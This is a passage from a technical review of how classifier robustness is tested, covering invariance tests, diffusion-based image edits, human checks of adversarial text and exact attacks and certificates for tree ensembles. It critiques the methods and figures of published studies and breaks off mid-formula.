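- A **minimum functionality test** is a set of simple examples with known answers. A classifier of reviews should label "The food was not good" as negative.
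- An **invariance test** makes an edit that should leave the answer alone, such as replacing one city's name with another in a complaint about a flight.
- A **directional expectation test** makes an edit that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "The service was awful" should not make a review more positive.

The last two are metamorphic relations, which Chen and colleagues proposed for ordinary software. The first involves no perturbation, but because its correct answers are known, it catches errors that an edit leaves unchanged.

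In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier used CheckList to find new bugs, although they had already tested the classifier extensively. These results measure how well CheckList helps people find bugs. They don't give a failure rate, because the testers choose the cases.

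### Irrelevant changes to clinical text

Invariance tests have since become common for language models that answer medical questions. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in another paper titled *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models 150 medical exam questions, then added a phrase before each question describing the patient as a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons with the original question (20.3%). Rates for individual models ranged from 16.0% for MedGemma 27B to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B.

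Each model contributed 900 comparisons, so the overall figure should equal the average of the six models' rates, which is 36%. It doesn't, so the overall figure and the separate rates can't measure the same thing. The researchers also sampled the models' answers with some randomness, so part of the change may have appeared even if they had asked the same question twice.

The program sometimes made faulty edits. When a question did not begin with an age in the expected form, the program described the patient as 45 years old. One resulting case opened with a 45-year-old white man and went on to describe a 25-year-old woman with double vision. A changed answer to that question may be caused by the contradiction rather than by bias about race or sex. Purkayastha and colleagues accept that their test can't isolate either cause.

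The study also included something close to a directional test. Each model had to make the smallest plausible change to a case that would make a specified different answer correct. For a question about the loading dose of heparin, one model raised the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, which correctly doubled the dose from 1,500 to 3,000 units. Only 228 of 900 attempts succeeded by the study's automated criteria. In more than half of the failed attempts, the model gave the same answer after the change as before.

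Two other studies have better controls. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) swaps the patient's gender, makes a message sound more uncertain or colourful, or turns a case into a conversation. It runs each model three times, which helps separate the effect of an edit from random variation, and collects 7,200 human readings on the same three treatment questions. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compares models with physicians after edits to gender and tone. If doctors also change their advice when a patient sounds less certain, the edit may have altered something medically relevant.

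### When the rules are wrong

Written rules let a program check whether a changed input is realistic, which is an advantage over asking people whether two images look alike. But if a rule is missing, the search will find failures on inputs that could never occur, and if a rule is too strict, the test leaves out real cases and makes the classifier look safer than it is.

Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, wrote 247 medical rules for attacks on a system that chooses health questions and predicts whether a person will die within four years. Attacks succeeded in 33% to 65% of cases, and Liu reports that 97.6% of the altered records were clinically plausible. But some of the rules exclude real patients whose outcomes the system has to predict correctly. One caps systolic blood pressure at 140 for people under 60, which excludes a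 50-year-old with untreated high blood pressure. Another requires anyone with chronic obstructive lung disease to have smoked or worked around harmful substances, which excludes some patients who never smoked. A third requires people with diabetes to have raised glucose, which excludes those whose medication works.

The bounds in *TabularBench* have a milder version of the same fault for loans. They come from the most extreme values in the training data, so they could rule out a real applicant who earns more than anyone in that data.

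Missing rules are probably more common. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review of 53 studies, found that 33 considered which columns an attacker can change and 38 enforced valid types and ranges. Only 13 did both and also accounted for relations between columns.

A tester can find overly strict rules by checking them against real records, since a rule that a genuine record breaks must be wrong. This check can't find missing rules, because real records obey those too. For software, the tester can get around this by building and running the altered program, as AIMED does. For text, someone has to read the edited sentence.

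## Whether an edit leaves the right answer unchanged

An edit exposes a classifier's error only if someone knows the correct class of the edited input. Tests inside a norm ball limit edits to a size so small that the correct class should never change, so testers don't have to check each edit. Structured edits are often much larger, so testers do have to check whether the correct class has changed. For example, an edited loan record can satisfy every written rule, but the applicant may no longer deserve the same decision.

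If the classifier was right about the original input, an edit can turn out in these ways:

| | The prediction stays the same | The prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **The correct class stays the same** | Correct | Error: an adversarial example |
| **The correct class changes** | Error: excessive invariance | Correct, if the prediction is the new class |

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines both errors using an oracle $O$ that always gives the correct class. For an adversarial example $x'$ made from $x$, the classifier's output changes, $f(x') \ne f(x)$, although the correct class does not, $O(x') = O(x)$. In excessive invariance, the output stays the same, $f(x') = f(x)$, although the correct class changes, $O(x') \ne O(x)$.

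Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations come from the same search but differ in whether the edit changes the correct class. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra et al., 2023) gives the example of a smile classifier. If someone edits the lips in a portrait until the prediction becomes "not smiling", the person may no longer be smiling, in which case the edit explains the classifier without showing a fault in it. If changing the hair colour has the same effect, the classifier has made an error.

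In tabular data, there may be no way to find out the correct class of an edited row. A lender knows whether a real applicant repaid, but not whether the same person would have repaid with a higher income. Edited digits, such as those behind the reachable classes on MNIST, are easier to judge because a person can look at them.

### Excessive invariance

A classifier that gives every image the same answer is perfectly stable but useless, because it ignores changes that should alter its answer. Jacobsen and colleagues show that an accurate classifier can also ignore some of these changes. In their constructed example, points in 500 dimensions lie on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the task is to tell which sphere each point is on. The classifier measures each point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates. It is still almost 100% accurate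 on random points, because those ten coordinates usually contribute only 2% of the squared distance.

For a typical point on the inner sphere, the classifier uses coordinates that contribute 0.98 to the squared distance and ignores the ten that contribute 0.02. If an attacker raises the ignored part to 0.71, the total becomes 1.69, or $1.3^2$, which puts the point on the outer sphere without changing the prediction. The L2 change is only $\sqrt{0.71} - \sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.70$. An attacker who has to keep the point on the inner sphere can never change the prediction, so a tester who looks only for changed predictions would find no fault there.

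Jacobsen and colleagues then looked for the same fault on MNIST. For each test digit, they searched rotated, shifted and resized training digits for the closest one with a different label. They copied over only the groups of pixels that seemed to matter, which changed about 26 pixels on average. A second version blended the two digits within an L-infinity budget of 0.3. Forty people then labelled the results. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 48 of the 100 digits with changed pixels and for 14 of the 100 blended ones. (The paper's headline rates of 55% and 21% appear to count the most common answer, without requiring 70% agreement.)

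An ordinary robustness test would count the new answers on those 14 blended digits as errors, so a classifier that agreed with people could have a robust accuracy of at most 86% on these 100 digits. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy above 89% under the same perturbation limit, though with only 100 digits the difference could be due to chance.

The experiment is weaker evidence that robust training causes the fault. On the blended digits that people relabelled, the ordinary network and the network trained on L-infinity noise were both wrong every time. On the relabelled digits with changed pixels, the ordinary network agreed with people on 54% and a network designed to resist L0 changes agreed on 38%, a difference of about nine digits. Another robust model agreed on 58%.

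Jacobsen and colleagues also give an example with a photograph that ImageNet labels "tennis ball". An almost invisible perturbation of the photograph has an L2 norm of 24.3, while removing the ball, which leaves a strawberry, has a norm of 23.2. Any L2 bound that allows the invisible change therefore allows the removal too. They call the case ambiguous because the original shows both objects. Both changes are also large by current standards. For a standard ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, a norm of 24.3 amounts to about 16 brightness steps per value, four times the usual L-infinity budget. The example shows that the L2 norm can rank changes in the wrong order, but it doesn't show that today's budgets are large enough to remove a tennis ball.

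Contrast sets test for excessive invariance directly. Someone who knows the task edits a test example slightly so that its correct label changes, and then labels the new version. For example, "hardly a dull moment" is praise for a film, while "hardly a moment that isn't dull" is a complaint. The classifier gets credit only if it labels both versions correctly. A classifier that always answers "positive" labels half of the sentences correctly but never a whole pair. But people have to write and label the edits, so a contrast set is limited to the changes they thought of.

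### Edits made by image generators

Image generators make it much easier to edit photographs for such tests. Most use a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into an image step by step, often guided by a text description. A program can edit a photograph by adding noise to it and then removing the noise, guided by a changed description.

LANCE, the method of Prabhu and colleagues, automates the whole test:

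1. A captioning model describes a test photograph, for example as huskies pulling a dog sled.
2. A language model changes one part of the caption: the subject, the object, an adjective, the background or the type of picture. A filter rejects edits that affect the class itself.
3. A diffusion model redraws the photograph to match the new caption while keeping everything else as similar as possible. Another filter rejects poor results.
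4. The tester compares the classifier's accuracy on the original and edited photographs.

They tried it on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers tend to rely on the surroundings:

| Classifier | Original | Redrawn, no edit | Random word changed | LANCE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
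| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

An edit can make the original label wrong. One replaced a typewriter with a stapler although the label was "space bar". Fifteen people checked a sample of 50 edited images. On average they found the original label still plausible for 95% and rated realism at 4.2 out of 5. But the other 5% could explain much of the loss of accuracy. If a classifier that is right 85% of the time correctly stops giving the old label on 5% of the images, its measured accuracy falls by about four points, and ConvNeXt lost 4.2 points in total.

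A plausible label may also not be the only correct one. When the program replaced huskies with schnauzers in a dog-sled photograph, ResNet-50 changed its answer from "dogsled" to "standard schnauzer". The network does seem to depend on the breed of dog, but its new answer is hardly wrong, because ImageNet has a class for each and the edited picture shows both. It would have been better to ask the raters whether the classifier's new answer was wrong.

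In *ImageNet-E*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) keep the original animal in each edited photograph so that the label stays correct. They start from 4,352 photographs in which someone has already outlined the animal. To change the background, they guide a diffusion model towards more or less visual detail and put the original animal back at every step. They can also shrink, move or rotate the animal before blending it into the scene. More complex backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 9.23 points across the models tested. Shrinking the animal to 5% of the picture lowered it by 18.34 points.

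An adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost an average of 19.0 points of accuracy across all these edits, compared with 15.7 for the ordinary version, although the adversarially trained model was also less accurate on the original images. A simpler fix was to train a ResNet-50 with randomly replaced backgrounds, which raised its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 77.5% to 79.0%.

An edit can change the right answer even if it preserves the animal's pixels. In one version of the test, the program chose backgrounds to mislead a classifier, and the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 29.9 points. A program that can redraw the background freely might draw something from another class, so people would need to check whether the original label still fits those pictures.

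### The named change or traces of the generator

A diffusion model may leave patterns in an image that people don't notice but a classifier responds to. If accuracy falls after the diffusion model changes a husky into a schnauzer, the cause could be the new breed or the redrawing.

The usual control is to redraw the photograph without editing it. This lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 points in the LANCE experiment and by an average of about 1.6 points in ImageNet-E. These small losses are reassuring, but an unedited reconstruction may contain fewer artifacts than an edited image. The Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ statistically, was 13.6 for Prabhu and colleagues' reconstructions and 55.4 for their edited images. Some of that difference must come from the new content, but the control clearly altered the images much less.

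Random edits, in which the program changes a random word, are a closer match, with a distance of 51.6. The LANCE edits lowered accuracy more than random edits did, by 4.8 points for ResNet-50, 4.6 for ConvNeXt, 2.9 for ViT-B and 1.9 for CLIP. CLIP lost 8.0 points in total with the LANCE edits, so it lost about 6.1 with random edits.

The opposite edit is another useful control. Li and colleagues found that simplifying the background lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points, although they had expected it to make animals easier to recognise. Complex backgrounds lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, so greater complexity can explain only about three of those points. The rest may come from losing the familiar surroundings or from the redrawing.

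To test the effect of the dog's breed, the generator could redraw the same photograph twice with the same settings, once with huskies and once with schnauzers. Both versions would contain similar traces. Real photographs of schnauzers pulling sleds would be a further check, if enough exist. However, they would share a problem that Li and colleagues point out with ObjectNet, a set of photographs that workers took of objects in their homes. New photographs differ from ImageNet in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the errors.

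### Chest X-rays that a clinician reads the same way

Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, used a diffusion model to search for images that make a classifier fail. Their prompt describes a chest X-ray of some pathology, with an invented word in place of the pathology's name. The program adds noise to a real X-ray, removes the noise guided by this prompt, and runs a classifier on the result. It then adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt until the classifier fails, keeping the diffusion model and the classifier fixed.

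AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The attack reduced DenseNet's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.389 for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and from 0.832 to 0.488 for a task with many diseases. The AUROCs of two other networks also fell to between 0.40 and 0.57.

A clinician's interpretation stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images in the atelectasis task and 73.8% in the task with many diseases, so most of the classifier's errors in the first task look genuine. In the second, the interpretation changed for about one image in four, and a classifier that changed its prediction on those images may have been right. Some interpretations might also have changed if the clinician had seen the same unaltered X-ray twice. Pal and colleagues call this an initial assessment and want several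 radiologists to repeat it, measuring how well they agree.

The experiment does not show what made the classifiers fail. The altered images look like ordinary X-rays, but the invented word has no meaning, so the change is not a structured edit that a radiologist could name. The experiment also compares the altered images only with the originals, so it can't separate the effect of the learned prompt from the effect of redrawing. Redrawing the same X-rays with an ordinary prompt would help. If DenseNet's AUROC stayed at about 0.79, the learned prompt would be responsible, but if it dropped to 0.5, ordinary redrawing would explain most of the damage.

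Pal and colleagues also report that their attack did more damage than projected gradient descent (PGD), but this comparison probably understates what norm-bounded attacks can do. In the atelectasis task, PGD lowered ResNet's AUROC only from 0.756 to 0.745, and it normally does far more damage when it has full access to an undefended network.

### What readers make of edited text

Researchers have asked people to check edited text more often than edited images, and these checks showed that many supposed classifier failures were not failures. Most of the attacks they checked replace words with near-synonyms until the classifier changes its answer. TextFooler, for example, turned a review that called a film "riveting" and "surprisingly romantic" into one that called it "baffling" and "surprisingly sappy". The classifier changed its answer from positive to negative, which was correct because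 the edited review is negative.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues asked people whether the word substitutions made by two attacks preserved a text's meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for an attack based on a genetic algorithm. They then made TextFooler's similarity requirements much stricter and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, but the attack's success rate on five datasets fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. In one attack that still succeeded, changing "film" to "films" in advice to skip a film and buy its soundtrack turned a correct negative prediction into a positive one.

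Strict limits also reject some good replacements, so this drop does not mean that all the excluded edits were invalid. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make the stronger claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks fail to preserve meaning. They asked people to rate single replacements in context, and 24% of TextFooler's passed. An attack usually replaces several words, so they multiplied the probabilities for the individual replacements. If each has a 24% chance of being acceptable, the chance that three are all acceptable is $0.24^3 \approx 1.4\%$. Averaging over attacks of different lengths gave about 4% for TextFooler.

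The multiplication treats the replacements as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate of the share of valid attacks too high, partly because readers are less likely to accept several changes together. But the estimate could also be too low. If some sentences have good synonyms for every word and others have none, acceptable replacements will cluster in the same sentences. In the extreme case, every replacement would be acceptable in 24% of the sentences, so 24% of the attacks would be valid.

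An edit can change a text's meaning without changing its correct class. A review that calls a film "funny" instead of "gripping" means something different but is still positive. Conversely, Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the answer if the task is to date the English. To decide whether a classifier made an error, people should label the edited text.

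Studies that asked for labels found more valid failures:

- *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), which introduced TextFooler, reports that labels for the original and altered texts agreed for 92% of film reviews and 85% of examples in a task about whether one sentence follows from another.
- *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacks on classifiers of sentiment and abusive language, had five workers judge each of 5,581 altered texts. The original label survived in 67.6% of cases, with a range of 61.1% to 73.9% across attacks.
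- Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label reviews altered by nine attacks. They gave the original label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the unaltered ones.

The last study allows a rough estimate of how many failures were real, because it also measured people's ordinary errors. Suppose that a share $s$ of the altered reviews kept their class and that people label those as reliably as unaltered ones. Then

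$$0.719 = 0.888\,s + q\,(1 - s),$$

where $q$ is how often people still give the original label to a review that has lost its class. If they recognise the opposite class as reliably as usual, $q$ is 0.112 and $s$ is 78%. If such reviews are so garbled that people guess, $q$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 56%. Somewhere between a fifth and nearly half of the supposed failures were therefore not clear errors by the classifier.

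People gave the original label to only 55% of the reviews altered by BAE, which uses a language model to find words that fit the context. A word can fit the context and still reverse the sentiment, as when "the film was good" becomes "the film was bad". For TextFooler the figure was 85.9%, not significantly lower than for unaltered reviews. This is compatible with the poor ratings Morris and Hauser gave TextFooler, because the attack often damages a review's meaning but leaves its sentiment recognisable.

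People can also find valid failures by hand without much difficulty. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), participants changed words in a text while seeing the classifier's response, and produced many adversarial examples that preserved the meaning. These examples were no more natural than those of the best algorithms, but the participants needed far fewer attempts. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) suggests reporting a "real" success rate that counts only altered texts that readers accept as having the original meaning. For classifiers, it would be better to count only altered texts that readers give the original label.

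Some recent checks still don't measure whether an edit changes the correct label. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) tests detectors of AI-written text against 36 ways of rewriting. Three people examined 300 pairs, and the paper reports that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and kept to the topic. But the correct label depends on who or what wrote the text, and a reader can't establish that by checking the topic. The tester has to record how each text was produced and decide in advance how to label a human text that a language model has rewritten.

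### A distance that depends on direction

People can't inspect every image that an adversarial search tries. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a distance called projected displacement, which measures how far a change moves an image towards training images of other classes. It should be small for changes that preserve the label and large for others.

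For an image $x$ and a training image $\tilde{x}$ of another class, let $u$ be the direction from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, scaled to length 1. The projected displacement of a change $\delta$ is

$$d_{\text{PD}}(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max(\delta \cdot u,\ 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\tilde{x} - x\|_2},$$

where $\tilde{x}$ ranges over 50 representative images from each other class. If the nearest such image is 100 away, moving 50 straight towards it scores 1. Moving 50 at right angles to that direction adds nothing. Random noise scores low for its size because, in so many dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to any given direction.

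In the paper's example, four changes to a photograph of a rose hip have the same L-infinity norm. The change that turns the image into another class scores 3.16. The other three keep the label. Of these, a change in colour saturation scores 0.38 and Gaussian noise 0.82, but motion blur scores 1.30, above the suggested limit of 1.

Muthukumar and colleagues tested the measure with 30 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. A limit on projected displacement could admit most of them and still exclude changes to another class, but no L-infinity limit could do both. Projected displacement performed about as well as DreamSim, a neural-network distance tuned to human judgements of similarity, but needs no such training. An attacker can search within the limit efficiently because the permitted changes form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). A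 variant ignores the background if someone outlines the object. It scored a change to the background at 0 instead of 1.4, and a change to the object at 1.78 instead of 0.68.

The exact version of the measure guarantees that no change scoring below 1 alters the correct class. But computing it requires knowing the correct class of every possible image, which would make the measure unnecessary. The practical version relies on training images and has no such guarantee. The test of class-changing edits was also easy, because each edit replaced the whole photograph with one from another class.

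Projected displacement works much less well for smaller edits, because a change cannot move an image further in any direction than the change's own L2 norm. Removing the tennis ball, a change with a norm of 23.2, could score 1 only if a representative image of another class were within 46.4 of the original. For a standard ImageNet picture, that distance is a typical difference of about 30 brightness steps per value, so the two photographs would have to be very similar. Projected displacement would almost certainly treat the removal as harmless.

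The same arithmetic affects the paper's results for robust classifiers. Muthukumar and colleagues ran AutoAttack with an L-infinity budget of 16/255, then shrank the perturbations to also satisfy a limit on projected displacement. Accuracy rose from 25% to 32% for the best of six ImageNet models and from 4% to 17% for the worst. These increases are not evidence that the excluded perturbations had changed the correct class, although Muthukumar and colleagues take them as a sign that the limit removes unsafe changes. Any extra restriction on an attacker can only raise robust accuracy, and their notation sets this limit at 16/255 too, far below 1. A limit of 1 would have excluded almost none of the perturbations, because none within the L-infinity budget has an L2 norm above about 24.3.

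## What it means when no failing edit is found

If a tester edits a photograph, people agree that the correct label hasn't changed, and the classifier now gets it wrong, then the classifier has a fault. How the tester found the edit doesn't matter, because anyone can repeat it and see the same error. A search that finds no failing edit is much weaker evidence, because there may be none or the search may have missed one. Measured robust accuracy goes up in both cases.

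### Ways to search for a failing edit

| Search | What it needs | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Full grid | A few settings, and a prediction for every combination | Many edits at once; failures between grid points |
| Random draws | A range for each setting | Failures that occupy a tiny share of the range |
| Gradients | The classifier's internals, and a loss that changes smoothly with the settings | Bumpy or flat losses; decision trees, whose output changes in jumps |
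| Surrogate | Enough of the classifier's answers to train a copy | Failures of the copy that don't fool the original |
| Predicted labels alone | Many queries to the classifier | A small query limit; getting stuck far from the nearest failure |

Testing every setting can prove that no edit in the range causes a failure if the settings are whole numbers. Mohapatra and colleagues tried every shift of small images, and every size and position of a square patch covering part of them. This took 1.4 seconds or less on average. A grid of angles always leaves some untested, because there are more angles between any two grid points. Even a million angles between 0 and 90 degrees leave gaps of 0.00009 degrees. A failure that narrow would rarely occur by accident, but it would make a claim of proof false.

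Grids also grow quickly as more types of edit are added. With ten settings per type, three types make 1,000 combinations and eight make 100 million. At 1,000 images a second, testing every combination on one photograph takes one second for three types and about 28 hours for eight.

The number of random draws a tester needs depends on how common failures are, not directly on how many types of edit there are. If 1% of the combinations of settings fail, 300 draws have a 95% chance of finding a failure. But if a failure requires each of eight settings to be in a particular tenth of its range, only one combination in 100 million fails, and 300 draws have a three-in-a-million chance of finding one.

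Gradients can guide a search through thousands of settings, but gradient-based search missed many failing rotations that a simple grid search found, and it doesn't work on a decision tree, which has no useful gradient.

### When the copy fails and the original doesn't

When a classifier's gradients are unavailable, the tester can train a surrogate neural network to imitate it, search the surrogate for failing edits, and try these on the classifier. This check rules out edits that make only the surrogate fail, but it can't reveal classifier failures that the surrogate doesn't share.

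Suppose that each of 100 images has an edit that makes the original classifier fail. A tester searches for failing edits on a copy of the classifier and finds one for 90 of the images, and nine of those edits also cause errors on the original. The tester reports a robust accuracy of 91%, although the true figure is 0%.

This is a particular risk with trees, because a neural network trained on a tree's answers tends to smooth over its sharp thresholds. The copy can agree with the tree on nearly every ordinary image and still misdirect the search. It would help if testers reported the share of the copy's failures that also fooled the original. In the example that share is only 10%, which would warn readers that the 91% is weak evidence about the classifier.

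### Searching with predicted labels alone

An outside auditor may see only the classifier's final answer. Wang and Cullina, in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, describe a search that needs nothing else. It edits the photograph with a diffusion model:

1. Add random noise to a compressed version of the photograph. The edit strength, between 0 and 1, sets how much.
2. Estimate in a single step what the redrawn image would look like, and ask the classifier for its label. Try up to 50 noise patterns.
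3. If one of them changes the label, adjust the noise to bring the image closer to the original without losing the change.
4. Redraw the image in full and check the label again. If the change has disappeared, start another round from the redrawn image at a lower strength. If no pattern worked in step 2, raise the strength.

With about 1,000 queries per image, the search changed ResNet-50's answer on 96.8% of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. But the result depends heavily on the highest strength allowed:

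| Maximum edit strength | Images with a failing edit, before extra refinement |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.6% |
| 0.4 | 35.5% |
| 0.5 | 75.4% |
| 0.6 | 97.3% |

An auditor who stopped at a strength of 0.3 would find no failing edit for about 94% of the images. Some of those images may have none at that strength. But Wang and Cullina say that gradient-based methods often succeed there by using fine noise, so the small share of images with a failing edit is partly due to the use of random search.

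Raising the limit allows stronger edits, which can change what the picture shows. Wang and Cullina stop at 0.6 for this reason. They measure realism with automatic scores, which can't establish that the original label is still correct, so some of the 97.3% may not be errors.

### Exact attacks on random forests

Kuriabov and colleagues conclude from their MNIST experiment that the random forest and the decision tree were the most robust "across all tolerance levels", with the forest ahead. They used surrogate models to search for edits that made either one fail, although better search methods for trees already existed.

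A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a certain pixel is brighter than 0.2, and the results lead to a leaf, which holds a prediction. In a forest of three trees with one test each, the first might vote "6" if pixel A is above 0.1, the second if pixel B is above 0.2, and the third if pixel C is above 0.6. Otherwise, each votes "2". If all three pixels are black, the forest answers "2" unanimously. Slightly brightening any one pixel changes no votes, so a gradient search detects no effect. The smallest change that flips the answer, in either L2 or L-infinity norm, is to raise A just past 0.1 and B just past 0.2, which gives "6" two of the three votes.

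Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, turned this reasoning into an exact method. It gives a standard optimisation solver a yes-or-no variable for every question in the forest. The answers must be consistent (a pixel below 0.2 is also below 0.5), lead to one leaf in each tree, and change the overall prediction. The solver returns the answers that need the smallest change to the input. A tester can add rules, such as requiring exactly one of several category columns to be 1, so the method also works for tabular data. If the solver proves that the smallest failing change exceeds the budget, "none found" means that no failing edit exists within that budget.

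Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models on 100 images of the digits 2 and 6. The forest and a boosted-tree model, which sums many small trees trained in sequence, had test errors of only 0.20% and 0.25%, but were the least robust under the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

The comparison with the neural network was unequal, this time in the network's favour, because the solver could not handle the network and the gradient search used instead may have missed smaller changes. But the solver did handle two logistic regression models, and the forest was less robust than both. Kuriabov and colleagues, however, found a forest more robust than logistic regression.

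The two studies used different forests and measured the size of a change differently, so both rankings could be right. Any change to 15 pixels or fewer is within the smallest tolerance in the MNIST experiment, so an exact L0 search on that forest would directly count at least some of the failures that the surrogate missed.

Exact search is not always practical because the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. When Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on more than 11 million edited digits, each with at most 28 changed pixels, the solver had not finished after a day. They used the best solution it found in an hour, so the true smallest changes may be smaller than the ones they report. This model appeared to be the most robust of all under L0, but it was less robust than the original boosted trees under the other three norms.

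The attack by Zhang and colleagues is a faster alternative. It starts from an input that the forest gets wrong and notes which leaf that input reaches in each tree. It then looks at combinations that differ in one tree's leaf, moves to the one closest to the original image that is still misclassified, and repeats until nothing closer turns up. They compared it with the exact method and with three general searches on boosted trees for MNIST:

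| Search | L-infinity change found, relative to the smallest | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 1 | 375 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2.07 | 0.237 |
| Cube | 4 | 4.42 |
| HopSkipJump | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT | 13.93 | 3.7 |

HopSkipJump and SignOPT use only predicted labels and follow the boundary between the classes. The boundary of a tree model looks like a staircase, and getting around a corner may require first moving further from the original image, which these searches don't do. Suppose the smallest failing change to an image is 0.01 and the budget is 0.03. At the average ratios in the table, the exact solver and the attack by Zhang and colleagues would find a failure within the budget, and the other three would find none.

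A single tree can be checked without a search. The inputs that reach a leaf form a box, with a permitted range for each pixel. The smallest edit that moves an image into the box shifts each pixel outside its range to the nearest edge and leaves the others alone. Because this makes every pixel's change as small as possible, it also gives the lowest value under any formula that never falls when a pixel changes more, such as the tolerance formula of Kuriabov and colleagues. They could have computed the decision tree's results exactly by checking each leaf in turn, and used the same formula in an attack like that of Zhang and colleagues to search the forest. Until someone does so, their experiment supports only the claim that a search guided by a neural-network copy found few edits that made the forest misclassify an image.

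### Proving that no failing edit exists

A certificate cannot miss a failure within a stated set of changes, because it covers all of them. For tree models, *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) checks a single tree in time proportional to its size. For forests, it computes a guaranteed lower limit on the size of the smallest failing change, hundreds of times faster than the exact solver. *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (2019) uses a logic solver that either proves robustness or returns a counterexample. The paper also found that a model's confidence is a poor guide to its robustness. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) instead restricts the form of the model so that the best attack on the whole ensemble is a sum of attacks on single trees.

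Mohapatra and colleagues extended certificates for neural networks from norm-bounded changes to edits such as rotation and changes of hue, with a tool called Semantify-NN. The tool adds layers that perform the edit in front of the network. The combined network takes the edit's settings, such as a rotation angle, as its input, while the photograph stays fixed. An existing verifier then computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over a wrong class across an interval of angles. If the bound is above zero, no angle in the interval can make that wrong class win.

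A brightness change shows why the extra layers help. Let two pixels have values of 0.6 and 0.3, and let a classifier answer "cat" if the first minus the second is positive. An edit adds the same amount $b$ to both, anywhere from −0.2 to 0.2. A verifier that treats the pixels separately has to allow for a first pixel of 0.4 and a second of 0.5, which gives −0.1 and no certificate. But one edit can't darken the first pixel and brighten the second. With $b$ as the only input, the difference is

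$$(0.6 + b) - (0.3 + b) = 0.3,$$

so the answer is "cat" for every permitted $b$.

Rotation is harder, because each pixel's value changes abruptly as the image turns. Mohapatra and colleagues divide the range into intervals of half a degree and each interval into 100 parts, which share some of the calculation. They averaged the results over 200 test images:

| Network | Certified in one piece | Certified with splitting | Failure found by grid |
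|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.63° | 46.24° | 51.42° |
| MNIST, trained on L-infinity noise | 1.38° | 45.49° | 46.02° |
| Road signs | 0.04° | 31.53° | 33.43° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 10.65° | 30.81° |

The true average is between the values in the last two columns. Those values differ by less than two degrees for road signs and by 20 degrees for the CIFAR-10 network. The table doesn't show whether the larger gap arises because the grid missed failures or because the certificate is too conservative.

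A lower limit for one network and an upper limit for another can show which is more robust. The ordinary MNIST network withstands at least 46.24 degrees of rotation on average, and the one trained on L-infinity noise withstands at most 46.02. Training on noise therefore didn't make the network more robust to rotation on this measure, regardless of how good the grid search was.

The angles would be smaller in a test that counted every wrong class. Mohapatra and colleagues considered one randomly chosen wrong class for each image, and a rotation too small to produce that class might still produce another. The networks were also small, and those for CIFAR-10 were only 60% to 70% accurate on unedited images.

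### Certificates for flipped concepts

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to certify a classifier's robustness to edits that no simple formula describes. They use an image generator with an internal list of concepts, each of which is present or absent. Flipping a concept and running the rest of the generator produces an edited image. They certify the classifier with a form of randomized smoothing that flips concepts at random instead of adding noise to pixels.

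Suppose that each concept flips with a probability of 0.1, and that an attacker flips one concept, say a bird's wing colour. Before the attack, 90% of the random copies have the original colour. Afterwards only 10% do, and copies with the changed colour are nine times as common as before. In the worst case, every wrong answer comes from a copy with the changed colour. If the usual answer had a share $p$ of the votes before the attack, with $p$ above 0.9, its share afterwards is

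$$0.1 + 9\,(p - 0.9).$$

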